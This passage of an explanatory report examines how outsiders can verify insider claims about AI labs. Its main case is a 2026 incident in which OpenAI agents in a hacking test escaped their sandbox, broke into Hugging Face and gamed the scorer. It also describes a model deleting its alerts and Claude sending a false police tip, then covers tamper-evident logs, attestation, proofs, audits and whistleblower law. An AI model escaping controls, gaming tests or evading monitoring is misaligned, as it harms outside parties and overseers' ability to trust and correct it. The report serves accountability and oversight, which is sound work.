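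Later inquiries confirmed much less than the publicity might suggest. Zatko repeated his main claims under oath to the Senate Judiciary Committee on September 13, 2022, but Agrawal declined to appear and the committee did not examine Twitter's systems itself. Elon Musk, who was trying to get out of buying Twitter, won permission to use the disclosures in court, then bought the company in October before a trial could test them.

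Two findings by the authorities concerned matters similar to Zatko's claims but did not confirm them. In May 2022 Twitter had paid $150 million for breaching the 2011 settlement, but the breach consisted of targeting advertisements with phone numbers that people had provided for security. In August a jury convicted a former employee, Ahmad Abouammo, of acting as an agent for Saudi Arabia. His trial showed that a foreign government had recruited people inside Twitter, but this happened years before Zatko arrived and did not involve India.

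The closest corroboration of Zatko's claim about access came from another insider. In January 2023 the Post reported that a former Twitter engineer had told the FTC that any engineer could still turn on a tool, once called "GodMode", to post from anyone's account. The engineer had worked with the same legal group as Zatko, so the two accounts were not fully independent, but the claim was about a specific piece of code that an investigator could look up. The FTC kept investigating after Musk bought Twitter, and the evidence it gave a court in 2023 was mostly about changes Musk had made. No regulator is known to have published the server counts or access lists that would show whether Zatko's numbers were right.

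### Three accounts of the Hugging Face break-in

Nearly all the evidence for Zatko's claims was on Twitter's systems. A failure that reaches another organisation also leaves records there, and the company at fault can't edit them. One such failure happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI's first public statement, on July 21, gave few dates. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* summarised OpenAI's account: its security team discovered the models' unusual activity, Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems, and the two teams then got in touch. A reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI noticed the activity first.

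Four days later, Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) gave a different account. Unnamed people familiar with the investigation said OpenAI had not realised its own agent was responsible until after Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, at least a week after the agent first misbehaved. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when Reuters asked what they were.

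Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, that it had logged more than 17,000 events from a weekend intrusion and did not know which model was behind it. Its later technical timeline, excerpted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. OpenAI gave its own dates on August 26, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and an accompanying technical report.

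| Event | Reuters, July 25 | Hugging Face's records | OpenAI, August 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models reach the internet and start the attack | Around July 9 | First recorded action on July 9 | July 8 |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | About two and a half days, ending on July 13 | July 11 to 13 |
| OpenAI notices unusual activity | Weekend of July 18 and 19 | Cannot show this | Alert on July 19 |
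| OpenAI connects it to Hugging Face | After July 16 | Cannot show this | July 20 |

The three accounts agree closely. Hugging Face's first recorded action was at 02:28 UTC on July 9, which was still the evening of July 8 in San Francisco, so the one-day difference in the first row may come from time zones. By its own dates, OpenAI worked out what the models had done 12 days after they reached the internet and seven days after the break-in ended. The unnamed sources were right about the delay and, if anything, understated it by saying "at least a week".

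Hugging Face's evidence wasn't fully independent. The company reconstructed the timeline from logs that the agents had left on an outside computing service, and OpenAI contributed to the report, as *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) noted. But Hugging Face had already dated the intrusion to the weekend of July 11 and 12 in its first account, published five days before OpenAI admitted any involvement. That account could not have borrowed from OpenAI's version.

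### How the two sets of records matched

Hugging Face's logs showed what the intruder had done but not who it was. OpenAI's technical report explains how the two companies found out. On July 17, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. After the alert on July 19, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials on July 20, Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in.

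That match alone could have been a coincidence, because some of the credentials the agents used had been exposed on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the account where the agents had stored their files. An unrelated attacker would be very unlikely to leave both traces. This is much stronger evidence than two people telling the same story, because each company had collected its records before seeing the other's.

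### Which insider claims held up

OpenAI's August account confirmed the central claims in the Reuters report, including the escape around July 9, the clues that staff found in internal logs on the weekend of July 18 and 19, and the delay in realising what had happened. It added that a security alert had prompted the search of the logs, which Reuters had left unexplained.

OpenAI also largely confirmed the claim about the escape notes that an agent had reportedly left for later versions of itself. It wrote that agents had set up an improvised message board and used it to share ways of reaching the internet. If these are the notes the sources meant, they were right about the contents but may have been wrong about the intended readers, since the agents were mostly writing to other agents running at the same time. The notes that Alabama has subpoenaed could settle this.

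Some details in Reuters' reporting needed correcting. Reuters wrote about a single agent, but two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, counted about 700 that took part in the attack. Reuters also reported that the companies first communicated about the hack on or around July 20, overlooking OpenAI's inquiry as a customer on July 17. These may be among the "several inaccuracies" OpenAI's spokeswoman had in mind, but correcting them does not make the company look better.

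Other claims still rest on sources alone:

- One person said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. The reduced safeguards in the July test don't confirm this, because a lab can reduce safeguards and leave the monitoring on.
- Four people said that OpenAI runs so many tests at once that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. The late discovery fits this explanation but could have had other causes.
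- One person said that Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI got in touch. Hugging Face confirmed by July 16 that it had told law enforcement agencies, without naming them.

According to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carried a New York Times report, two employees emailed top executives months before the break-in to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The Times saw the messages, so the evidence for the warning doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards comes from the two employees, but records of changes to the test systems could confirm it.

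### What OpenAI knew before July

The dispute over when OpenAI "noticed" the problem depends partly on what signs of it there were. According to OpenAI's technical report, in late May an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to the same hacking test. The employees on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. A week later the agents knocked out an internal system by overloading it, and OpenAI found that they had taken control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed hacking tests on July 7.

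OpenAI did not know until July 20 that its models had attacked Hugging Face, but some of its staff had known for weeks that models were getting around their restrictions. The company says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. It concedes that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. An insider who leaked the June 27 ticket at the time could have shown that someone saw the warning and let the test continue. The ticket alone would not show whether letting it continue was reckless, because the person on call may not have known what the team in May had seen.

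Reuters reported none of this in July, and nobody could have learned it from Hugging Face's logs. OpenAI's admission is easy to believe, but the company may have left out other things.

### What outsiders found that OpenAI had not reported

In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence in outside records that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face users' accounts as early as May 13 and used them to probe the site, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). OpenAI said its August report had already disclosed the May 13 event. The report does describe an agent using an exposed credential that day to look for a file, but researchers who reviewed the evidence said the probing seemed to go further than that. They and OpenAI agreed that nothing connected the probing to the July break-in,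 and the researchers found no sign that it had succeeded.

OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki earlier in the year. Nolan (2026) reported that the company confirmed this only after Reuters published the story, in which unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. Because the wiki was a separate site, reporters could check those statements against it. In another case, involving the software library RubyGems, two people told Reuters that OpenAI's staff learned their AI was responsible only after an outside safety group, the Nightingale Collective, found the activity.

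These discoveries show a weakness in the independent review that OpenAI arranged. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, but asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. The reviewers could not use a week of transcripts from July to find out what had happened in May.

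The transcripts showed why the agents attacked, which Hugging Face's logs could not. According to early reports, they attacked to steal the answers to their test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could produce the answers within hours of finding one another, and that they spent most of their effort on getting the automated scorer to treat the answers as legitimately obtained. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. A victim's records are better evidence than the lab's of what happened to the victim, but usually only the lab's records show what its models were trying to do and what its staff knew.

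### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

A much smaller incident left a record with a police department. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by government agencies, during tests and internal work. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (October 2026). The site marked the tip as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", while Anthropic said the incidents' overall impact was minimal.

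Suppose an Anthropic employee had told a reporter about the tip in August. The reporter could have given the police the date and some of the wording and asked whether they had received it. If the police had confirmed it, that would have been strong evidence that the employee was telling the truth, even if Anthropic had said nothing. The police might have refused to discuss a tip about a murder with a reporter, but they could have confirmed it to an investigator.

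The police had a record of the false tip, but they could hardly have discovered on their own that a model sent it, because such a tip looks much like one from a person. Anthropic had the record of who sent it. An employee who wants outsiders to be able to check such a claim should record which organisation the model contacted, when, and what it sent. Speed also matters because many organisations delete spam after a few weeks.

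## Tamper-evident records and cryptographic proofs

The Philadelphia police happened to hold a record that Anthropic could not edit. Most safety tests never touch another organisation, so the only records are on the lab's own systems, where staff can change or delete them. Even if an insider copies an evaluation log before that happens, the lab can call the copy a forgery, and log files, unlike many emails, don't usually carry a signature. A lab can prevent both problems by giving outsiders a cryptographic fingerprint of each record before anyone disputes it.

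### Publishing the hash first

A common hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters, called a hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Suppose a lab publishes the hash of an evaluation log on June 1, and in October an insider gives the log to a reporter. The reporter hashes the file and compares the result with the published hash. If they match, neither the insider nor the lab has altered the log since June 1. Cryptographers call the published hash a commitment.

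A plain hash can give away a short record. If the whole record is "Hacking test: fail", anyone can hash that line and the same line with "pass", and see which one matches. A score from 0.0 to 100.0 has only 1,001 possible values, and a laptop can try them all in a fraction of a second. The lab therefore joins a long random value, called a salt, to the record before hashing it:

commitment = H(salt + record)

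With a 128-bit salt, a guesser would have to try about 3 × 10^38 salts for each possible score. But anyone who later reveals the record must also reveal the salt, so an insider who copies only the log can't prove anything with it.

### One root for eight records

A lab with many records can commit to all of them with a single hash by using a Merkle tree. With eight evaluation records, it first hashes each record with its own salt to get h1 to h8. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one is left:

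h12 = H(h1 + h2), and likewise h34, h56 and h78

h1234 = H(h12 + h34), and likewise h5678

root = H(h1234 + h5678)

The lab publishes the root before it releases the model. Say record 3 shows that a ten-day test stopped after three days. An insider who wants to prove this discloses record 3, its salt, and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The outsider then computes:

1. h3, from the record and its salt
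2. h34, from h3 and h4
3. h1234, from h12 and h34
4. the root, from h1234 and h5678

If the result equals the published root, record 3 was in the lab's log before the release. The three hashes reveal nothing about the contents of the other seven records.

Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of about a million records needs twenty hashes, or 640 bytes. If an insider has to request them from a company server, though, the server may record who asked. The lab could avoid this by giving all staff the hashes of every record, about 32 megabytes in total, so that they could compute the proof on their own computers.

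The Merkle root must be stored where the lab can't replace it, such as in a regulator's files or several newspapers. The technique is mature: since 2018, Google's Chrome browser has required new website certificates to be recorded in public logs built on Merkle trees. It would also reveal tampering by a model. In a simulated break-in, GPT-5.3-Codex deleted the alerts it had set off, and a root stored elsewhere would have shown that something was missing.

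Tamper-evident records also help an honest lab. If an insider says that a required review never happened, the lab can reveal the review and its path to a root it published before the accusation. This would show that staff didn't write the review after the accusation.

### What the log can miss

A Merkle tree makes changes to a record detectable, but it doesn't establish that the record was true when it was made. If a grader marks a dangerous answer as harmless, the root will match the false grade. If a colleague's messages later contradict that grade, though, the grader can't change it without detection, because the altered record would no longer match the root.

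The lab might also leave a test out of the log. Sequence numbers help if the test software assigns each number when a test starts, before anyone knows the result. A log that jumps from 411 to 413 then shows that somebody removed a test. But if a researcher runs the test with other software, the test gets no number and the log shows no gap.

Timestamps from outside the lab limit backdating. If an outside organisation records a new root every hour, anyone can find out to within an hour when a record entered the log. That could have settled much of the earlier dispute about whether a biology test finished before a release meeting on June 12. The timestamp dates only the record's entry, which could come days after the test.

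A lab could also keep a second log for the tests it wants to hide. If it gives the regulator the root of one log and the public the root of the other, they can discover this by comparing roots. If nobody outside knows about the second log, the best remedy is to check the public log against the lab's use of computers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this "compute accounting". A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors check the register, and the data centre then shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation.

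Checking a lab's log of chip use works much better for detecting hidden training than hidden tests. Suppose a lab runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, which is 7.2 million chip-hours, and its log accounts for 99.9 percent of them. The remaining 7,200 chip-hours are far too few to train a leading model, but enough to run a test on 100 chips for three days.

### Hardware that signs what it ran

Trusted hardware can produce a record without relying on the lab's staff to write it. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a computer with encrypted memory, designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or change what runs inside it. In a process called attestation, the chip signs a statement of which program it has loaded, using a secret key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains how an auditor compares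 the program's fingerprint in the statement with the published fingerprint of the public source code. If a public log keeps these statements, an outsider can check later what ran on a given day.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, applied this to a common standoff in which a lab won't show its model and an auditor won't show the test questions. Their method has five steps:

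1. The sealed environment starts a public program and creates a fresh encryption key, and the hardware signs a statement that ties the two together.
2. The lab and the auditor check the statement. The lab then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test.
3. The program runs the test and releases a single overall score.
4. The hardware signs the score together with hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and the program publishes the result in a public log.
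5. When someone uses the model later, the hardware can sign a statement that the reply came from a model with the same hash.

The last step would expose a lab that tested checkpoint 41 and released checkpoint 47, because the hardware would sign a different hash for the released model.

Schnabl and colleagues tested their method on Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that they compressed to 4 bits per parameter to fit Amazon's sealed environments. These environments had no graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run such models. The prototype handled 1.84 tokens per second, against 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. At those speeds, 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours and cost $5.80, instead of eight minutes and $0.12, which makes the prototype 48 times as expensive. Most of the increase came from using an ordinary processor instead of a GPU, which the price table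 shows is the source of the 21.7-times figure in the paper's introduction. Sealing the environment only about doubled the cost, and the researchers expected a total overhead of around five times on GPUs that support sealing.

Google has since tried outside tests on a commercial model. In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced a pilot that used "cryptographically secure environments" in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was tested with unreleased prompts by AVERI, an AI auditing institute, and then by Singapore's AI Safety Institute. This is an important step because neither side had to reveal its secrets to the other. But Flash-Lite was a small model from the previous year, and a lab has less to fear from a bad result on such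 a model than on one it is about to launch.

Outsiders must also trust whoever makes the hardware. In the prototype this was Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, which would make it an awkward guarantor of Anthropic's test results. A lab could repeat the test on several makers' hardware and let each outsider decide which to believe, but Schnabl and colleagues point out that a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model.

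Attestation also covers only the program that the chip measures, and secrets can leak from other parts of a provider's system. Miller describes a recent campaign in which the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, a company that passes prompts on to providers, then disconnected three of those providers, apparently including Phala, which runs only on trusted hardware. Saying that a system runs in a sealed environment is therefore a weak answer to a security complaint, even though the incident doesn't show that anyone broke the hardware.

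### Proving a score without showing the model

A lab can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a secret model got a stated score, without requiring anyone to trust a chip maker. The lab first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, then, without revealing the weights, proves that the committed model produced the score.

These proofs are possible because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Most of the work in running a language model is multiplying large grids of numbers. Suppose a lab says that grids A and B multiply to give C. The checker picks a column of random numbers, r, and tests whether:

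A(Br) = Cr

For grids of 10,000 by 10,000, the full multiplication takes about a trillion steps and the check takes about 300 million. If both sides use arithmetic modulo a prime near two billion, a wrong C passes with a probability of at most one in two billion. Proof systems use more elaborate versions of this check for a model's multiplications and compare its other steps with lookup tables. The checker never sees the weights. It receives only a few values derived from them, hidden by random masks, and evidence that these values fit the commitment. The lab can compute the check's "random" numbers by hashing everything it has already committed to, which stops it from choosing convenient ones.

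South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, showed that this could work for test scores. It was extremely slow, and they concluded that the cost ruled out leading models. Researchers have since made proofs for much larger models:

| Source | Model size (parameters) | Measured proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 | 46 minutes per token | Yes |
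| Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | 131 seconds, for only the main operations | Yes |
| Solberg (2026), in *Sable* | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve, as Solberg describes it | 401 billion | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens, in batches | Yes |

South and colleagues also needed a 219-gigabyte key file for their tiny model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which runs on a single GPU. By default, it proves one new token for each stretch of text it processes. That makes it about 300 times faster per proved token than the 2024 system, on a model 1.6 million times larger, though the hardware was different.

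A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so one token is enough. At FlashProve's measured speed, proving the answers to 2,000 questions of about 1,000 tokens each would take roughly five hours (2,000 × 1,024 ÷ 111 tokens per second). A lab could easily spend that long before a launch. The overhead is still very high for everyday use, at 70 to 95 times according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

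Sable proves whole replies, but its proofs leak a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that around 19,000 proofs would completely reveal a secret model, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation. It commits to a model's calculations in a Merkle tree and reveals only the values along a path through the model. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds for a model that an earlier zero-knowledge system took 388 seconds to prove. However, a single check could miss a small cheat, and each proof includes some of the model's weights.

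If a lab knows the test questions in advance, it can train a model to answer them and then prove a score that is accurate but meaningless. Liang and colleagues prevent this by having the lab commit to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the questions.

A more stubborn problem is that most of these systems prove results about a copy of the model. The proofs need exact whole numbers, but labs run their models with rounded decimals, and the rounding can change slightly from one run to the next. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that the copy "is not what runs". In Solberg's tests, the copy's top-ranked next token differed from the original's at about 14 percent of positions, compared with 7 to 9 percent for FlashProve, depending on the text. Test scores differed much less, and two of Solberg's copies scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on a test of general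 knowledge. A proved score is therefore good evidence about the real model if the lab also shows that the copy and the original score alike, but it can't settle a dispute over a fraction of a point.

Song's own system checks random samples of the real calculation and allows for rounding. But at its default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass. Stricter settings require more computation, and one of the system's proofs already took 450 seconds for a model of only 0.6 billion parameters.

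Even a perfect proof can certify a misleading score. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test, they were looking for ways to get stolen answers accepted. A proof would have shown that the models gave those answers, but not where they got them. A model that deliberately did badly on a biology test would also have a valid proof of its low score.

### Proposals for checks between countries

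Researchers have worked out more ambitious checks for treaties between governments that don't trust each other. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, proposed six layers of verification, each meant to work largely on its own. Three rely on people, including whistleblowers. The others are technical:

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
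| Security features in AI chips | Chips log traces of what they run, for confidential analysis | Countries may not trust the chip's suppliers, and may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have inspected copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total computing, while trusted computers rerun part of the declared work | Each side needs a cluster of computers that the other trusts |

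Baker and colleagues thought countries could use the layers that rely on people before the others. They expected that violators could get around all three technical layers until research made substantial progress.

Scher and Thiergart were similarly cautious, writing that most of the methods they studied needed years of research. But they thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure processor, which inspectors could attach to existing chips, in less than two years. They also expected basic versions of secure model testing to be available soon, and Google's pilot fits that forecast. The other methods are still mostly at the research stage. In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss sealed hardware, zero-knowledge proofs, reruns and sensors, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

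### What would work for a single company

The methods in both papers are designed to withstand cheating by governments, which can hide data centres and tamper with chips at the factory. A single company is much easier to check, because a regulator can send inspectors, question staff and punish lies. Scher and Thiergart note that many of their methods would also work for domestic rules.

A lab could start publishing the root of its evaluation log this week, at almost no cost. A company's computing use is also easier to account for than a country's, because many labs rent their computers from cloud providers and can't edit the providers' bills or usage records. An inspector could compare these records with the log without waiting for anyone to build special sensors or network taps. The cloud provider may own shares in the lab, as Amazon does in Anthropic, but it would take a serious risk by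 falsifying its own billing records for a customer.

Sealed hardware would be most useful for tests where the auditor's questions must stay secret. Zero-knowledge proofs are harder to justify inside an audit, because an auditor with proper access can run the real model without the extra computation or the whole-number copy that a proof requires. The proofs are justified when the public has to check a claim without trusting any auditor, such as the claim that the model answering users today is the one that passed the test.

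The simplest tool, the published root, may also meet the most resistance, because a lab's lawyers will see that it makes damaging records harder to disown. Staff might respond by writing less down. The lab could still delete old records to save space or protect privacy, since the hashes alone reveal nothing, but an insider who kept a copy could still prove it was authentic. The lab also has to start publishing roots before any dispute, because a first root published after an accusation shows only what the files contained once the lab knew what it was accused of.

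## Auditors and protected channels for disclosure

A published hash can show that nobody has altered an evaluation log, but someone still has to read the log to judge whether it supports an insider's claim. An auditor can do this if the lab agrees, and a government agency can sometimes do it without the lab's consent. Insiders also need a legal way to tell the auditor or agency where to look.

### Four levels of audit

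In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed auditing the companies that develop the most capable models. They define an audit as "rigorous third-party verification" of a company's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need deep access to information the company does not publish. Several of the people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that might carry out such audits, including AVERI and METR, so they have an interest in labs adopting it.

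They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one system can still mislead. A lab might guard its public product well while running an unreleased model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment that an audit of the public ChatGPT would not have covered.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

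| Level | Time and estimated cost | What the auditor can use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one model, with its filters on or off, and a few internal documents about it |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs, computing records, release decisions, reports of past incidents, and interviews with staff from several teams |
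| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The weights of every model, any system or decision, internal messages about safety, and continuous monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and inspections at short notice |

At AAL-1, the auditor runs its own tests on the model but mostly takes the company's word for everything else. It could discover that the model writes working attack code, or that the lab lacks a document that its policy requires, but it could not tell whether the lab's documents match what staff did.

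An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. It repeats a sample of the lab's own evaluations, reads release checklists and asks staff how they make decisions in practice. It also checks that the model it examined is the one the public is using. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an auditor could reliably confirm that a lab had skipped a test or left out a basic security control. But it could do so only in the areas it sampled, and it would assume that the company was not deceiving it.

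At AAL-3, the auditor can look at anything and watch the lab make major decisions. It could therefore confirm most omissions by searching everywhere a missing review might be. Brundage and colleagues expect an auditor at this level to detect most concealment, but not a very sophisticated deception that compromised the monitoring.

AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor has to assume the lab will cheat. Several teams with no shared dependencies would check one another's work, and insiders could earn bounties for reporting hidden computing. Only this level is meant to catch relatively small secret jobs, such as a test the lab ran and left out of its records.

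The proposal recommends AAL-1 for all frontier companies and, in the near term, AAL-2 for the most advanced ones. In January 2026, it estimated that AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year and the two higher levels in 2027 at the earliest.

An insider's tip could make an AAL-2 audit much more powerful. Say a lab ran 200 tests last year and cut one of them short. An auditor who examines 20 at random has a 10 percent chance of picking that one. If an engineer names the test, the auditor can compare its log with the plan and the list of computing jobs. For a claim this specific, AAL-2 is probably enough unless the lab has falsified several sets of records.

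### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the proposal, a lead auditor may not own shares in the lab, and everyone else on the team must disclose any they own. Auditors must wait before taking a job at a lab, and people leaving a lab must wait before becoming auditors. Auditors must also keep audits separate from consulting, and their fee cannot depend on the result.

An auditor might still go easy on a lab in the hope of being hired again. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the lab to pay. For the lower levels, they call for research on alternatives, with progress by the end of 2026.

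Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it supplies more than 10 or 15 percent of their fees. The AI industry has too few leading labs for an auditor specializing in them to follow this rule easily. An auditor whose only clients were six labs paying equal fees would get about 17 percent of its income from each. It could stay under the limit by also auditing smaller AI companies, or the state could collect a levy from all the labs and assign the auditors itself.

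### What outside reviewers could see in 2026

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had no more access to models than an ordinary customer. Evaluators who did see private information usually worked under confidential contracts, and labs could greatly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits.

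Reviewers saw a little more in 2026. Irregular and Apollo Research tested GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI reported their results in its own system card. The results covered the model's capabilities and behavior, so they could not settle the later complaint about missing safeguards. AVERI's test of a small Google model also did not examine the company's practices.

METR and Redwood Research saw much more in their review of the Hugging Face break-in and published their own findings, but OpenAI chose which week they examined. Choosing what reviewers examine can therefore matter as much as controlling what they publish, and readers are less likely to notice that choice.

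OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. The promises are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A lab could apparently keep its promise by paying for a three-week test of one model, which would give almost no evidence of whether its staff skip tests. Outsiders should ask each lab which records its auditor may read.

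### What the law lets insiders report

Auditors and regulators depend on tips from people who fear losing their jobs. The main laws and proposals protect different people and different kinds of report:

| Law | Who is protected | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and older state law | Any employee for breaches of the law; only some safety staff for catastrophic danger | Breaches of the law, or a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage | Attorney general, federal authorities, or managers; other state agencies for breaches |
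| New York's existing law, on which its RAISE Act relies | Employees and contractors | Breaches of the law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors or public bodies |
| EU whistleblower rules | Employees, contractors and others who learned something through work | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Internal channels, national authorities or the EU AI Office |
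| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees; a 2026 version adds contractors | Breaches of the law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | Government or managers |

SB 53 gives its widest protection to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the text on FindLaw, a lab may not punish these employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent them from reporting it, if they have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. The risk must take a particular form, such as a model that helps create a biological weapon, carries out a cyberattack on its own or escapes its developer's control.

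Legal protection for the engineer who says a ten-day test stopped after three days may depend on the lab's published framework. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its framework, and California's older whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a breach. If the framework required ten days, the engineer is protected whatever their job. If it promised only "appropriate testing", the engineer might be protected only if they are a covered employee and reasonably believe that the shortened test put more than 50 people at risk. A vague framework therefore gives staff fewer breaches to report.

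Late changes to SB 53 have drawn a lot of criticism. The San Francisco Public Press reported that earlier drafts protected contractors, board members and employees in any role, but that amendments between September 2 and 5, 2025 removed protection for most of them. Tracy Rosenberg of the privacy group Oakland Privacy said that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know that a danger was large enough for the protections to apply. An earlier version, described in a California Assembly committee analysis, also required yearly audits by outside firms, which the final law dropped.

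LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* makes a similar point about the threshold, which seems to exclude a danger that would kill 49 people. It also notes that labs often hire contractors to attack their models in search of weaknesses, which is the kind of work that uncovers dangers. The law protects neither these contractors nor the staff of outside evaluation firms. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, a tiny amount for a lab with revenue above $500 million, though an employee can also sue.

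Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a group that co-sponsored the law, defended the narrower definition. He told the Public Press that if too many people had these protections, more might use them unfairly and reveal trade secrets. That worry is reasonable for disclosures to the press, but SB 53 protects only reports to authorities and people inside the company, so a contractor who tells the attorney general about a dangerous model is unlikely to give a competitor anything.

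A better defence of SB 53 is that it protects more people than its critics suggest. It expressly covers dangers that have not yet caused harm, although the Public Press's comparison table lists it as giving no protection before harm occurs. Every employee can also report a breach without predicting deaths. LawAI points out that this lets employees correct a company's false statements about its safety framework, at least to the authorities. If an employee shows that a report contributed to being fired, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who used it and quarterly reports to directors.

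The law applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Its heavier duties apply only to large developers, a category that also depends on revenue. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as developers above the computing threshold, and only OpenAI as a large developer. Labs seldom publish their training figures, so outsiders may not know when another company passes the threshold.

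New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has no such list of catastrophes for whistleblowers. Their protection comes from the state's existing law, which covers contractors and can apply to a serious danger to a single person. Similar standards are well established elsewhere. LawAI's *AI Frontier Models Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025) cites a federal law that protects railway workers who report hazardous conditions in good faith, and an Illinois law on dangers to employees or the public.

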